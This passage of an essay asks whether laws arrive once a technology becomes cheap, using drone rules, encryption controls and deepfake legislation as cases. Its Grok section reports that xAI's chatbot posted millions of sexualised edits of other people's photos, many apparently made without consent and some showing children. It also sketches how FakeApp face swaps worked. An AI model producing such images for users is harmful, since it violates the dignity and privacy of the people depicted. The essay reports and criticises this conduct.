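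Low prices contributed indirectly to these limits by helping Chinese firms dominate the market. But drones had been cheap for twelve years when the FCC imposed its ban, and rivalry with China explains the timing better than price does. If the ban keeps out the cheapest new models, it will probably raise drone prices.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, to allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, which deliveries and pipeline inspections need. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House had been reviewing the final version since July 2026, and that it was still not out on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. The proposal would make some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to drones. In January the FAA reopened public comment on that point.

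### What the dates show

The table has separate columns for business and hobby flights because the law treated them very differently. The first demonstration could be either the radio-controlled models of 1937 or the small electric quadcopters that Draganfly, a Canadian company, began selling around 1999. The table uses 1999 because modern rules mainly concern aircraft like Draganfly's.

| | Business flights | Hobby flights |
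|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1999 | 1999 |
| Cost collapse | 2013 | 2013 |
| Mass access | Not by 2020 | 2015 |
| First law | 2007, FAA notice | 2015, registration rule |
| Main law | 2016, Part 107 | 2018, federal statute |
| First enforcement against users | 2013, Pirker | By 2014, a fine for a crash in Manhattan |
| Timing ratio, first law | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Timing ratio, main law | 1.21 | 1.36 |

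An early penalty against a supplier came in 2018, when the FCC proposed to fine a shop $2.8 million for selling illegal drone transmitters.

Starting from 1937 moves all four ratios closer to 1, but none crosses it. If the collapse is dated two years earlier or later, the ratio for Part 107 stays between 1.06 and 1.42, and the ratio for the 2018 statute stays between 1.19 and 1.58. The European rules of 2019 have a ratio of 1.43. The home builder's date of 2017 is less favourable to the claim, because it gives Part 107 a ratio of 0.94, which places the rule just before the collapse.

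The weak form therefore holds for the main laws on both kinds of flight, if we go by the price of a ready-made drone. It fails for the first restriction on businesses, which came when drones were still expensive.

Hobby flying is better evidence for the strong form. The FAA's legal definition of an aircraft never changed during this period, and the agency had known since at least 1981 that models could endanger other aircraft. It relied on voluntary guidance for more than forty years while flying took skill, then required registration within three years of the Phantom's launch. Its stated reason was the number of inexperienced owners, so price mattered mainly because a low one attracted so many of them. A drone that was cheap but still hard to fly might well have stayed under the voluntary guidance.

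## Why was encryption controlled before it was cheap?

Of the five cases, encryption is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that regulators act when a technology becomes cheap. The US government restricted encryption when few people outside governments and banks used it, then lifted most of the restrictions just as the public began using it. New laws aimed at phones and messaging apps followed in the 2010s, and courts and legislators are still arguing over them.

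### What a key does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Traditionally both sides needed the same key, so they first had to exchange it safely. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed in 1976, gives each person two linked keys. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the owner's private key will unlock it, so strangers can write to each other in secret. The calculation is slow, so programs usually use it only to send a short random key and then encrypt the message itself with a faster, conventional cipher. If that cipher has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try keys one by one. Engineers measure key length in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

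**longest search in seconds = 2^(key length in bits) ÷ keys tested per second**

Public keys have to be much longer than symmetric keys because there are quicker ways to attack them than trying every key. Lengthening either kind makes an attack more expensive, so a legal limit on key length limits what an intelligence agency has to spend to read a message.

### Professors and arms law

US export law treated encryption devices as munitions, along with tanks and missiles. Selling one abroad required a licence from the State Department, and the rules also covered technical data. The rules caused little trouble while most encryption experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, but then university researchers began publishing. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced RSA,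 a practical public-key system, and *Scientific American* offered readers copies of their paper.

That July, an engineer named Joseph Meyer wrote to the professional society that published much of this work. He warned that sharing papers with foreigners, including at an October conference, could break arms export rules. Meyer worked for the NSA but did not mention it, and the agency said he had acted on his own. MIT delayed mailing the RSA paper for several months. Stanford's lawyers thought publication was legal but worried about defending students, so Hellman presented two students' work himself.

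In April 1978, the government imposed secrecy orders on two applicants for patents on encryption devices: George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and a group of inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai. The orders, issued under a 1951 statute, forbade them to discuss their inventions on pain of up to two years in prison. After public protests, the government withdrew both orders within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. He argued in public that open research could help foreign governments protect their messages and so damage American intelligence. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle,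 one of Hellman's former students, but it could not keep the paper private. A programmer named John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online, and nobody was prosecuted.

A threat to a state monopoly prompted the controls, as it did for some other technologies that states held first. No large group of people had been harmed, no disaster had occurred and no industry was losing money. Officials did accept some civilian encryption. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that banks came to rely on. The NSA had pressed IBM, which designed the cipher, to accept a 48-bit key instead of the 64 bits originally planned. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a government could spend $20 million to build a machine that would find any DES key in about a day.

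Price may have mattered a little even then. Nicolai's device was an inexpensive voice scrambler for truck drivers' radios, so officials could have worried about a mass market. But Davida, who had designed a cipher and had no product to sell, received the same kind of order.

### PGP crosses the border

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, the email program that most of Whitten and Tygar's volunteers later failed to use. He hurried the release because a Senate bill urged communications companies to make sure the government could read customers' messages when the law allowed it. Users soon copied PGP abroad, and volunteers outside the United States helped write the next version, which came out in 1992 with a 128-bit key.

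In 1993, US customs officials began investigating whether Phil Zimmermann had exported a munition, his encryption program PGP, without a licence. Export law did not restrict what Americans used at home, but a free program on the internet was hard to keep in one country. Printed books were exempt, so in 1994 the State Department let an engineer export a textbook containing encryption code but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, which people overseas could scan. Prosecutors closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging anyone.

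Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held in 1996 that computer source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, so the appeals ruling never became a lasting precedent.

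### The Clipper chip

Officials also tried to preserve police wiretaps. In 1992 AT&T was preparing to sell a device costing about $1,200 that would encrypt phone calls with DES. The Clinton administration persuaded the company to use a government-designed chip called Clipper instead, and announced the plan in April 1993. Clipper had an 80-bit key, but the government would hold keys that let it decrypt calls, an arrangement known as key escrow.

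1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and its own permanent key. Two federal agencies each stored one of two numbers that together produced that key. Neither number was any use alone.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing the serial number and a copy of the temporary key, which it had locked with its permanent key. A further key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole block.
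4. Police who tapped the call used the common key to read the serial number, then showed both agencies their legal authority to listen.
5. The agencies released their numbers, and the police combined them to recover the permanent key, unlock the temporary key and hear the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw at the third step. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to prove that the block was genuine, but 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, so a user could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted one. On a related device this took about 42 minutes on average. The call would then be encrypted, but the block would contain no key that the police could use.

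The US government made Clipper a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, but few private customers wanted it. Foreign buyers had an obvious reason to avoid a phone whose decryption keys were held by the US government.

### The $250,000 machine

In 1992 software companies and the government agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. From 1995, Netscape's web browser made encryption automatic for millions of people. Because of the export rules, Netscape produced a strong version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995, a French student broke the encryption on one message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

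In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had backed Bernstein's lawsuit, announced that it had built a machine to break DES. The machine cost less than $250,000, contained more than 1,800 custom chips and tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would take to try every key, ignoring small differences between ciphers.

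| Key length | Example | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export software from 1992 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 9 days |
| 80 bits | Clipper | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | PGP's second version | 120 billion billion years |

A small charity could now afford to break the cipher that the government had recommended to banks. The low limits no longer helped only the NSA, because they left customers open to attack by anyone with a modest budget.

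The government relaxed the rules in stages:

- **1996:** An executive order moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in a way to recover keys.
- **1998:** The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger encryption for banks, insurers and some other businesses.
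- **2000:** Companies could sell consumer products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

About half of American adults were online by 2000. Wide use had given powerful businesses a reason to oppose the controls, since online shops needed secure payments and software firms were losing foreign sales. Free copies of encryption software abroad also made the controls harder to enforce. Cheap encryption therefore led to deregulation, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

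### Phones that their makers can't open

Encryption in a browser protects data on its way to a company, which can then read it. End-to-end encryption keeps the keys only on users' devices, so the company that carries a message can't read it. Few people used it while it required a program like PGP. Apple built it into iMessage in 2011, and WhatsApp extended it to all of its roughly one billion users in 2016.

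In September 2014 Apple announced that it could no longer extract data from passcode-protected phones running its new software, and Google promised to encrypt Android phones by default. Encrypting a phone now took no skill and almost no time. Within weeks, FBI director James Comey warned that police would be unable to read a phone's data even with a warrant.

The dispute reached court after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had an iPhone that one of them had used for work. The phone slowed down repeated guesses at its passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. In February 2016 a judge used a general statute from 1789 to order Apple to write software that would remove these protections. Without them, each guess would take about 80 milliseconds, so the FBI could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes.

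Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other customers. Before a judge could rule on its objections, the FBI paid an outside firm to open the phone, reportedly for about $900,000, and dropped the case. Senators drafted a bill to make companies decrypt data under court order, but it never came to a vote, and neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has settled the question. Cheaper tools may have reduced the pressure to settle it. By 2018 a company was selling police a device that could unlock 300 iPhones for $15,000, or $50 each.

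### Australia and Britain order companies to help

Australia passed its *Assistance and Access Act* in December 2018. The Act, which remains in force, lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help, order it to provide help that it can already give, or order it to build a new capability. Agencies can't make a company introduce a "systemic weakness", though critics have argued that the definition is unclear. Ministers justified the Act by saying that encryption had become common, covering more than 90% of the data that federal police lawfully intercepted. Police reported only voluntary requests in the Act's first two years, but a company may cooperate more readily when it knows that an order could follow.

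Britain had already passed a law in 2000 allowing police to demand people's encryption keys, but the government did not bring this power into force until 2007, when ministers said that encryption had become widely available. The *Investigatory Powers Act* (2016) lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators.

In early 2025 the government used this power against Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data only on customers' devices. The order covered iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain in February and challenged the government's powers before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national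 security cases. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but two of its judges refused in April.

In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported a new order that October, according to the tribunal's latest public judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The new order is believed to cover only British users (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge in October 2025, after circumstances changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026. Liberty, a civil rights group, is bringing a related case with Privacy International (Liberty, 2026).

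On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. British customers still can't turn the setting on. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who argues that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help police. This resembles the equilibrium adjustment that Kerr described in judges, since the government wants to restore access that a new product removed. But a back door could expose customers who are suspected of nothing, and Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer quoted by Martin, says that an order that can remove encryption from millions of people shouldn't be as secret as a live police operation.

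### Europe's dispute over message scanning

Some companies search private messages for images of child sexual abuse. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) explains that software turns each image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of confirmed abuse images. This doesn't work on a server that receives only end-to-end encrypted data. The alternative is client-side scanning, in which a phone checks an image before encrypting it.

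The European Union passed its first law on such scanning when it did because legal definitions had changed. In December 2020 messaging services came under an older privacy directive, which left no clear legal basis for voluntary scanning. Legislators passed a temporary exemption in 2021. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed permanent rules, including compulsory scanning that could extend to encrypted messages. Member states could not agree to make scanning compulsory, and by November 2025 they had settled on a voluntary version, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*.

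The temporary exemption expired in April 2026 while negotiators were still arguing. In July the EU restored it until April 2028, but Parliament's amendments excluded end-to-end encrypted communications, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. France voted for the text but objected that the exclusion was "very broad", in a statement recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026).

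The permanent law was still unsettled in early December. Parliament's negotiators want searches to target particular users with a judge's permission, while the Commission and member states want more freedom to scan, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine governments want companies to be able to look for new abuse images and attempts to groom children, as well as known images. It also describes a provisional agreement to leave encrypted content out. But a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, would remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt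 vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December.

Supporters of client-side scanning argue that matching known images works and protects privacy. A group of security researchers replied in 2021 that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Neither argument depends on the price of encryption, but the dispute would matter far less if only a few experts used encryption.

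### One technology or two targets?

On the simplest reading, encryption refutes the claim that regulators act when a technology becomes cheap. The US government acted within about a year of the first practical public-key system, when few people could use it, and withdrew its main controls after the cost collapsed. Governments evidently don't wait for a mass market when they fear losing a monopoly of their own.

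On another reading, export controls and the later laws addressed different problems. Export controls were meant to stop foreign states from hiding their messages. Those states could afford encryption even when it was expensive, so a fall in its price for ordinary people hardly mattered. The later laws concern police access to the data of ordinary suspects, who gained strong encryption only when it became free and automatic. American export law supports this distinction because it did not restrict domestic use.

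Clipper does not fit this reading well. It was designed for wiretaps on ordinary suspects and came more than twenty years before default phone encryption, in response to a $1,200 device. Britain's 2000 statute was also early. But Clipper was voluntary, and Britain did not bring its power into force until seven years later, when encryption was more widely used. The 1978 secrecy orders are harder to reconcile with this reading, because they also stopped Americans from selling to other Americans.

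Dividing a case after seeing its dates is also risky, because almost any early law could be assigned to a separate target. The division is reasonable here only because the export rules had a different legal scope and stated purpose. It still narrows the claim to technologies that threaten the public or the police, excluding those that threaten a state's advantage over its rivals.

The table uses separate dates for the two targets of regulation, exports and police access. For exports, the starting point is RSA, and the release of Netscape's browser marks the collapse in cost. For police access, the starting point is PGP, and the introduction of default phone encryption marks the collapse.

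| | Exports and publication | Police access to users' data |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1977 | 1991 |
| Cost collapse | 1995 | 2014 |
| Mass access | 1995 | 2011, iMessage |
| First legal action | 1978, US secrecy orders | 2000, UK statute on keys |
| Main law | 1992, US 40-bit limit | 2016, UK statute |
| First enforcement against suppliers | 1978, US secrecy orders | By 2013, US order to the email service Lavabit |
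| First enforcement against ordinary users | None known | By 2009, UK convictions for withholding keys |
| Timing ratio, first action | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Timing ratio, main law | 0.83 | 1.09 |

The munitions list is older than public-key encryption, so it appears in the table as existing law. Treating the 40-bit limit as the main export rule favors the claim, because the limit relaxed stricter controls. Its ratio stays between 0.75 and 0.94 even if the collapse came two years earlier or later. It exceeds 1 only if the collapse is dated to PGP's release in 1991, but many people couldn't use that program.

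The British statute's ratio is too close to 1 to be conclusive, since it falls to exactly 1 if the collapse came in 2016. Australia's 2018 Act has a ratio of 1.17, which stays above 1 even with a 2016 collapse. Starting from iMessage in 2011 would raise both ratios.

Encryption is therefore evidence against the weak form of the claim. The modern laws on police access modestly support the weak form, and the reasons British and Australian ministers gave lend some support to the strong form, but neither outweighs the decades of earlier control.

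## Did deepfake law follow free and easy tools?

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of something that never happened. The word dates from 2017, but US law on realistic computer-made images is two decades older. That law, like the first controls on encryption, came when hardly anyone could use the technology.

### The 1996 ban

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban on sexual images of children to computer-generated pictures that appeared to show a minor. Congress feared that such pictures would encourage abuse and that abusers would use them to persuade children to take part in sex. It also expected people who owned sexual photographs of real children to escape conviction by claiming that a computer had made them.

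That last fear was a prediction, and by 2002 the government could not name one defendant who had been acquitted this way. To show how lifelike computer imagery had become, Justice O'Connor cited *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, a 2001 film that cost about $137 million to make.

A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged the law, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down the ban on computer-generated images by six votes to three. The Court had let states ban child pornography in 1982 because producing it involves abusing a child, but Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that a computer-generated image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The Court also found the Act too broad, since it could cover a serious film in which adult actors played teenagers. It held that the government could not ban lawful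 images merely to make it easier to convict people over unlawful ones.

The lack of proven harm mattered more to some Justices than to others. Kennedy objected mainly that the harm depended on what a viewer might later do, so better statistics might not have changed his mind. Justice Thomas cast the sixth vote against the ban, which would have fallen 5–4 even if he had voted to uphold it. He called the government's interest "speculative" because no defendant had yet successfully claimed that his images were computer-generated. He thought Congress should be free to pass a narrower law if technology ever made real abuse images impossible to prosecute. O'Connor replied that Congress didn't have to wait for harm to occur.

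The Act's ban on "morphing", or altering an innocent picture of a real child to make it sexual, survived because nobody challenged it. Kennedy noted that morphed images affect real children. The ban was the closest earlier equivalent of modern deepfake law, and it had been in force for about twenty years before deepfakes had a name.

In 2003 Congress replaced parts of an earlier law with the *PROTECT Act*, which covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" pictures of a real minor. The Act also bans obscene images of children, however they are made. In May 2024 federal prosecutors used that second ban, by then 21 years old, to charge a Wisconsin man. They said he had made thousands of obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion, a free image generator released less than two years earlier.

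### How making a deepfake became easy

In 1997 researchers in California demonstrated Video Rewrite, a program that changed a speaker's mouth movements to match new words. In 2016 a research system called Face2Face let one person control another's face in a video live. A year later, a University of Washington team turned recordings of Barack Obama's voice into realistic video of him speaking. 600 WREC's *This Deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg Tests Facebook's Fake Video Policies* (2019) describes how a small company then built on Face2Face and the Washington team's work. Until late 2017, though, making a convincing fake usually required a specialist.

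That changed when a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who claimed to be a hobbyist programmer, began to post pornographic videos with the faces of famous women, as VICE recounts. In January 2018 another user released FakeApp, a free program that let other people do the same. It worked roughly like this:

1. The user collects hundreds of pictures of two people, A and B.
2. A neural network learns to compress each face into a short list of numbers that captures its pose, expression and lighting. It uses the same compression for both people.
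3. The network also learns to rebuild each face from those numbers, with a separate rebuilding stage for each person.
4. To make the fake, the program compresses A's face from a video frame and rebuilds it with B's stage. The result is B's face with A's expression.
5. The program pastes the new face into the frame and repeats this for the whole video.

The second and third steps take a powerful computer many hours, and each new pair of faces needs its own training. In *I created my own deepfake*, Lee (2019) described how he, as a beginner, put a *Star Trek* character's face on Mark Zuckerberg. It took two weeks and cost $552, mostly for rented computing. He was impressed that a novice could do so well, but Daily Dot (2019) concluded from the same test that realistic fakes were still out of reach for most internet users.

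Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, removed most of this work. A company trains the model once on a vast collection of pictures, and each user needs only a sentence or a single photograph.

| Date | Tool or test | Money | Time and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Video Rewrite | Research budget | Specialists |
| January 2018 | FakeApp | Free, but needs a fast graphics card | Hundreds of pictures and many hours of computing |
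| June 2019 | DeepNude, an undressing app | $50, or free with a watermark | About a minute |
| December 2019 | Lee's face swap | $552 | Two weeks |
| 2023 | Video of a person talking | A few dollars | Eight minutes |
| December 2025 | Photo editing by Grok on X | Free | One short request |

If Lee worked for 30 hours and his time was worth $20 an hour, his video cost $1,152. The 2023 figure comes from WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake*. Even if the software cost $10, the 2023 video cost about $13 with the maker's time included, so the cost fell roughly 90-fold. If half of all attempts failed, it still fell about 45-fold. The comparison is imperfect because a talking portrait is easier to fake than a moving head in existing footage.

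The skill required also fell quickly. In March 2022, after a clumsy deepfake showed Ukraine's president announcing a surrender, Fortune (2022) reported that perhaps only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing one. Eighteen months later, Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023) described a commercial service that needed only a two-minute video of the customer and no special skill.

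Based on these tests, 2023 is the best date for when convincing video became cheap. Fake nude photographs became cheap sooner. DeepNude's developer withdrew the app within days of the first press reports, but copies spread, and by mid-2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. People without any software could also pay someone else to make a deepfake, as VICE's reporter did when she commissioned a pornographic one of herself for $30.

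### 174 state laws

The first state laws on deepfakes came in 2019, well before the tools were easy for everyone to use. According to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), Virginia added sexual deepfakes to its law on "revenge porn", and California let victims sue. Texas banned deceptive videos intended to influence an election. Hawaii and Georgia passed laws on sexual images in 2021.

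Most states acted much later. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 174 state laws from 2019 to 10 July 2025, with 82% of them in 2024 and 2025.

| Period | Laws | Laws per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | About 31 | 6 |
| January 2024 to 10 July 2025 | About 143 | 94 |

The later rate is slightly too high because most legislatures do the bulk of their work in spring, and the period includes two springs but only one autumn. States passed about 79 laws in 2024, 52 of them by 10 July. They passed 64 by the same date in 2025. If the rest of 2025 followed the 2024 pattern, that year's total would be about 97, and the average for the two years would be 88 a year, still 14 times the earlier rate.

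Other trackers give very different totals because they count different things. MultiState's 2024 figure of 29 laws covers only sexual deepfakes. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analysed 319 bills, most of which never passed. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* found 125 bills introduced in 2025, while Ballotpedia's figures for that year add up to 335, partly because Ballotpedia includes bills carried over from 2024. CAID also requires an AI keyword, so it probably misses laws that add "digitally altered" pictures to an older statute. Ballotpedia's count leaves out the laws on computer-generated images of children that some states have had since the 1990s.

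The surge has since levelled off. In its next annual count, Ballotpedia found 58 new laws by late July 2026, down from 64 by the same point in 2025 (summarised in Ryan, 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). Forty-eight states now have laws on sexual deepfakes and 33 on political ones. With so few states left to pass a first law, a slowdown was likely whatever happened to the technology.

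CAID links the growth in deepfake bills to cheap tools. In states whose sessions follow the calendar year, it found one deepfake bill in 2022 and 59 in 2023, the first full year when free image generators and voice cloning were widely available. Harm was growing too. MultiState cites a count of 113,000 sexual deepfakes uploaded to 35 websites in the first nine months of 2023, about twice the monthly rate of 2022.

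But several scandals came at almost the same time. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, and New Hampshire voters received the cloned-voice call. That year also had a presidential election, which helps explain the interest in political deepfakes, and states may have copied one another's bills. The yearly totals can't separate these causes from the fall in cost.

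### The Take It Down Act

The main federal deepfake law, the *Take It Down Act*, began with a school case. In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, made fake nude pictures of several girls in his year. Elliston Berry, one of the girls, and her mother took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill in June 2024. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

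A schoolboy could make the fake only because the software had become so easy to use. The victim's story shaped the bill, but far fewer classmates would have made a convincing fake when it took two weeks and $552. The Act is therefore a plausible example of a low price leading to a law by way of a scandal.

The Act makes it a crime to publish a real or fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without that person's consent if the publication is meant to cause harm or causes it. Images of public concern are exempt, and separate rules cover minors. The Act also requires platforms to remove an image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) began enforcing that duty on 19 May 2026, after reminding 15 large companies of the deadline.

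Criminal cases came at about the same time. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two people who allegedly posted thousands of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, politicians and acquaintances, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. In June the government seized two web addresses belonging to CFake, a site for sexual deepfakes of famous women. The department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first such seizure under the Act. TechSpot reports that the site held about 300,000 images of about 14,000 people and drew 4 million views a month. French police arrested an alleged administrator in Nice.

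Tools for making the images have been harder to remove. In May 2026, a year after the Act passed, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" services that were still operating. These services turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC objected that the sites had no process for victims to request removal, and threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It did not accuse the companies of breaking the Act by offering the tool, so a service might satisfy this part of the law by adding a complaint form.

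### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Users could tag Grok in a public reply to a post and ask it to do something with that post. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a free feature that let them alter other people's photographs this way. Many asked Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and it posted the results publicly.

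Musk drew attention to the feature on 31 December with an edited picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Three groups tried to estimate how many were sexual:

| Source | Images examined | Result |
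|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 from 1–7 January | At least 41% showed sexualised women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 11 days | 65% showed sexualised men, women or children |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The best-known estimate, 3 million sexualised images from Grok in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million. For a random sample of that size, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The group's estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone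 could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000.

The definition of a sexualized image affects the 3 million figure much more than the sampling does. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as images of people in sexual poses. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes that the researchers did not see the original pictures or the requests, so they could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs, how many of the originals were already sexual, or whether the people shown had agreed. The 3 million figure is not a count of people undressed against their will.

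Other evidence suggests that consent was often missing. *Grok Unleashed*, the AI Forensics study (Bouchaud, 2026), found that 97.5% of replies tagging Grok came from someone other than the original poster, although many of those replies asked for something other than a picture. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

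About 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, or 2.4 images each. At that rate, 4.6 million images would mean nearly 2 million users. The true number is probably lower, because a partial sample misses many of each person's requests.

Undressing software had been cheap for years, but people had to seek it out, and what they made with it mostly stayed on specialist websites. The largest of these, Mr. Deepfakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The Center estimated that Grok produced that many sexualised images in less than four hours, although a picture of someone in a bikini is usually much milder than a pornographic video.

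### A price returns

On 8 January X limited Grok's public image generation to paying subscribers, whose plans cost about $8 a month, and this reversed part of the fall in price. A person who wanted one picture as a joke now had to pay about $8 for it, while someone who made 100 a month paid about 8 cents each. In Surden's terms, X had restored a small structural constraint that mainly affected casual users.

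Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. The payment requirement was probably a major reason, since X did not announce a ban on pictures of real people in revealing clothing until about a week later. Public attention may also have been fading, and some users may have feared that a payment would identify them. But the requirement applied only to Grok's public account on X. Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private, and Futurism notes that the web version remained free.

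Governments responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. According to Zeale, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had already made "urgent contact" with X and xAI, India issued a formal notice, and French ministers referred the matter to prosecutors. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the *Online Safety Act*, a 2023 law on harmful content. The British government promised to bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent. Parliament had passed the offence in 2025 but, as with the power to demand encryption keys, the government did not bring it into force straight away.

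These governments could move so fast because they all relied on laws or powers they already had. They acted after the scandal rather than when undressing software first became cheap.

### Bans on the tools

The first deepfake laws punished people who published images. Newer laws restrict the companies that supply the software, which makes sense once millions of people can create these images but only a few firms make the tools.

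On 7 May 2026, Minnesota became the first state to prohibit website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic nude images from a photograph of an identifiable person. Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $500,000. Legislators had considered a similar bill in early 2025, after a woman discovered that someone she knew had made such pictures of her and dozens of other women, so the effort did not start with Grok.

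xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company* quotes its complaint, which calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The company argued that it already prohibited such images and had sued users who evaded its safeguards. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 September, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to challenge it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October an appeals court put the ban on hold while the case continues, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. It gave no reasons.

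The Supreme Court found the 1996 Act overbroad, so xAI's choice of argument is natural. But the facts are worse for xAI than for the challengers in *Ashcroft*. Minnesota's law protects identifiable people, as did the 1996 Act's ban on morphing, which nobody challenged. The trial judge could also point to the technology's "undisputed harm", where Thomas had seen only speculation. People had used cheap tools for years by then, which produced the evidence of harm that Congress lacked in 1996. This gives late laws a practical advantage in American courts, even if legislators would have liked to act sooner.

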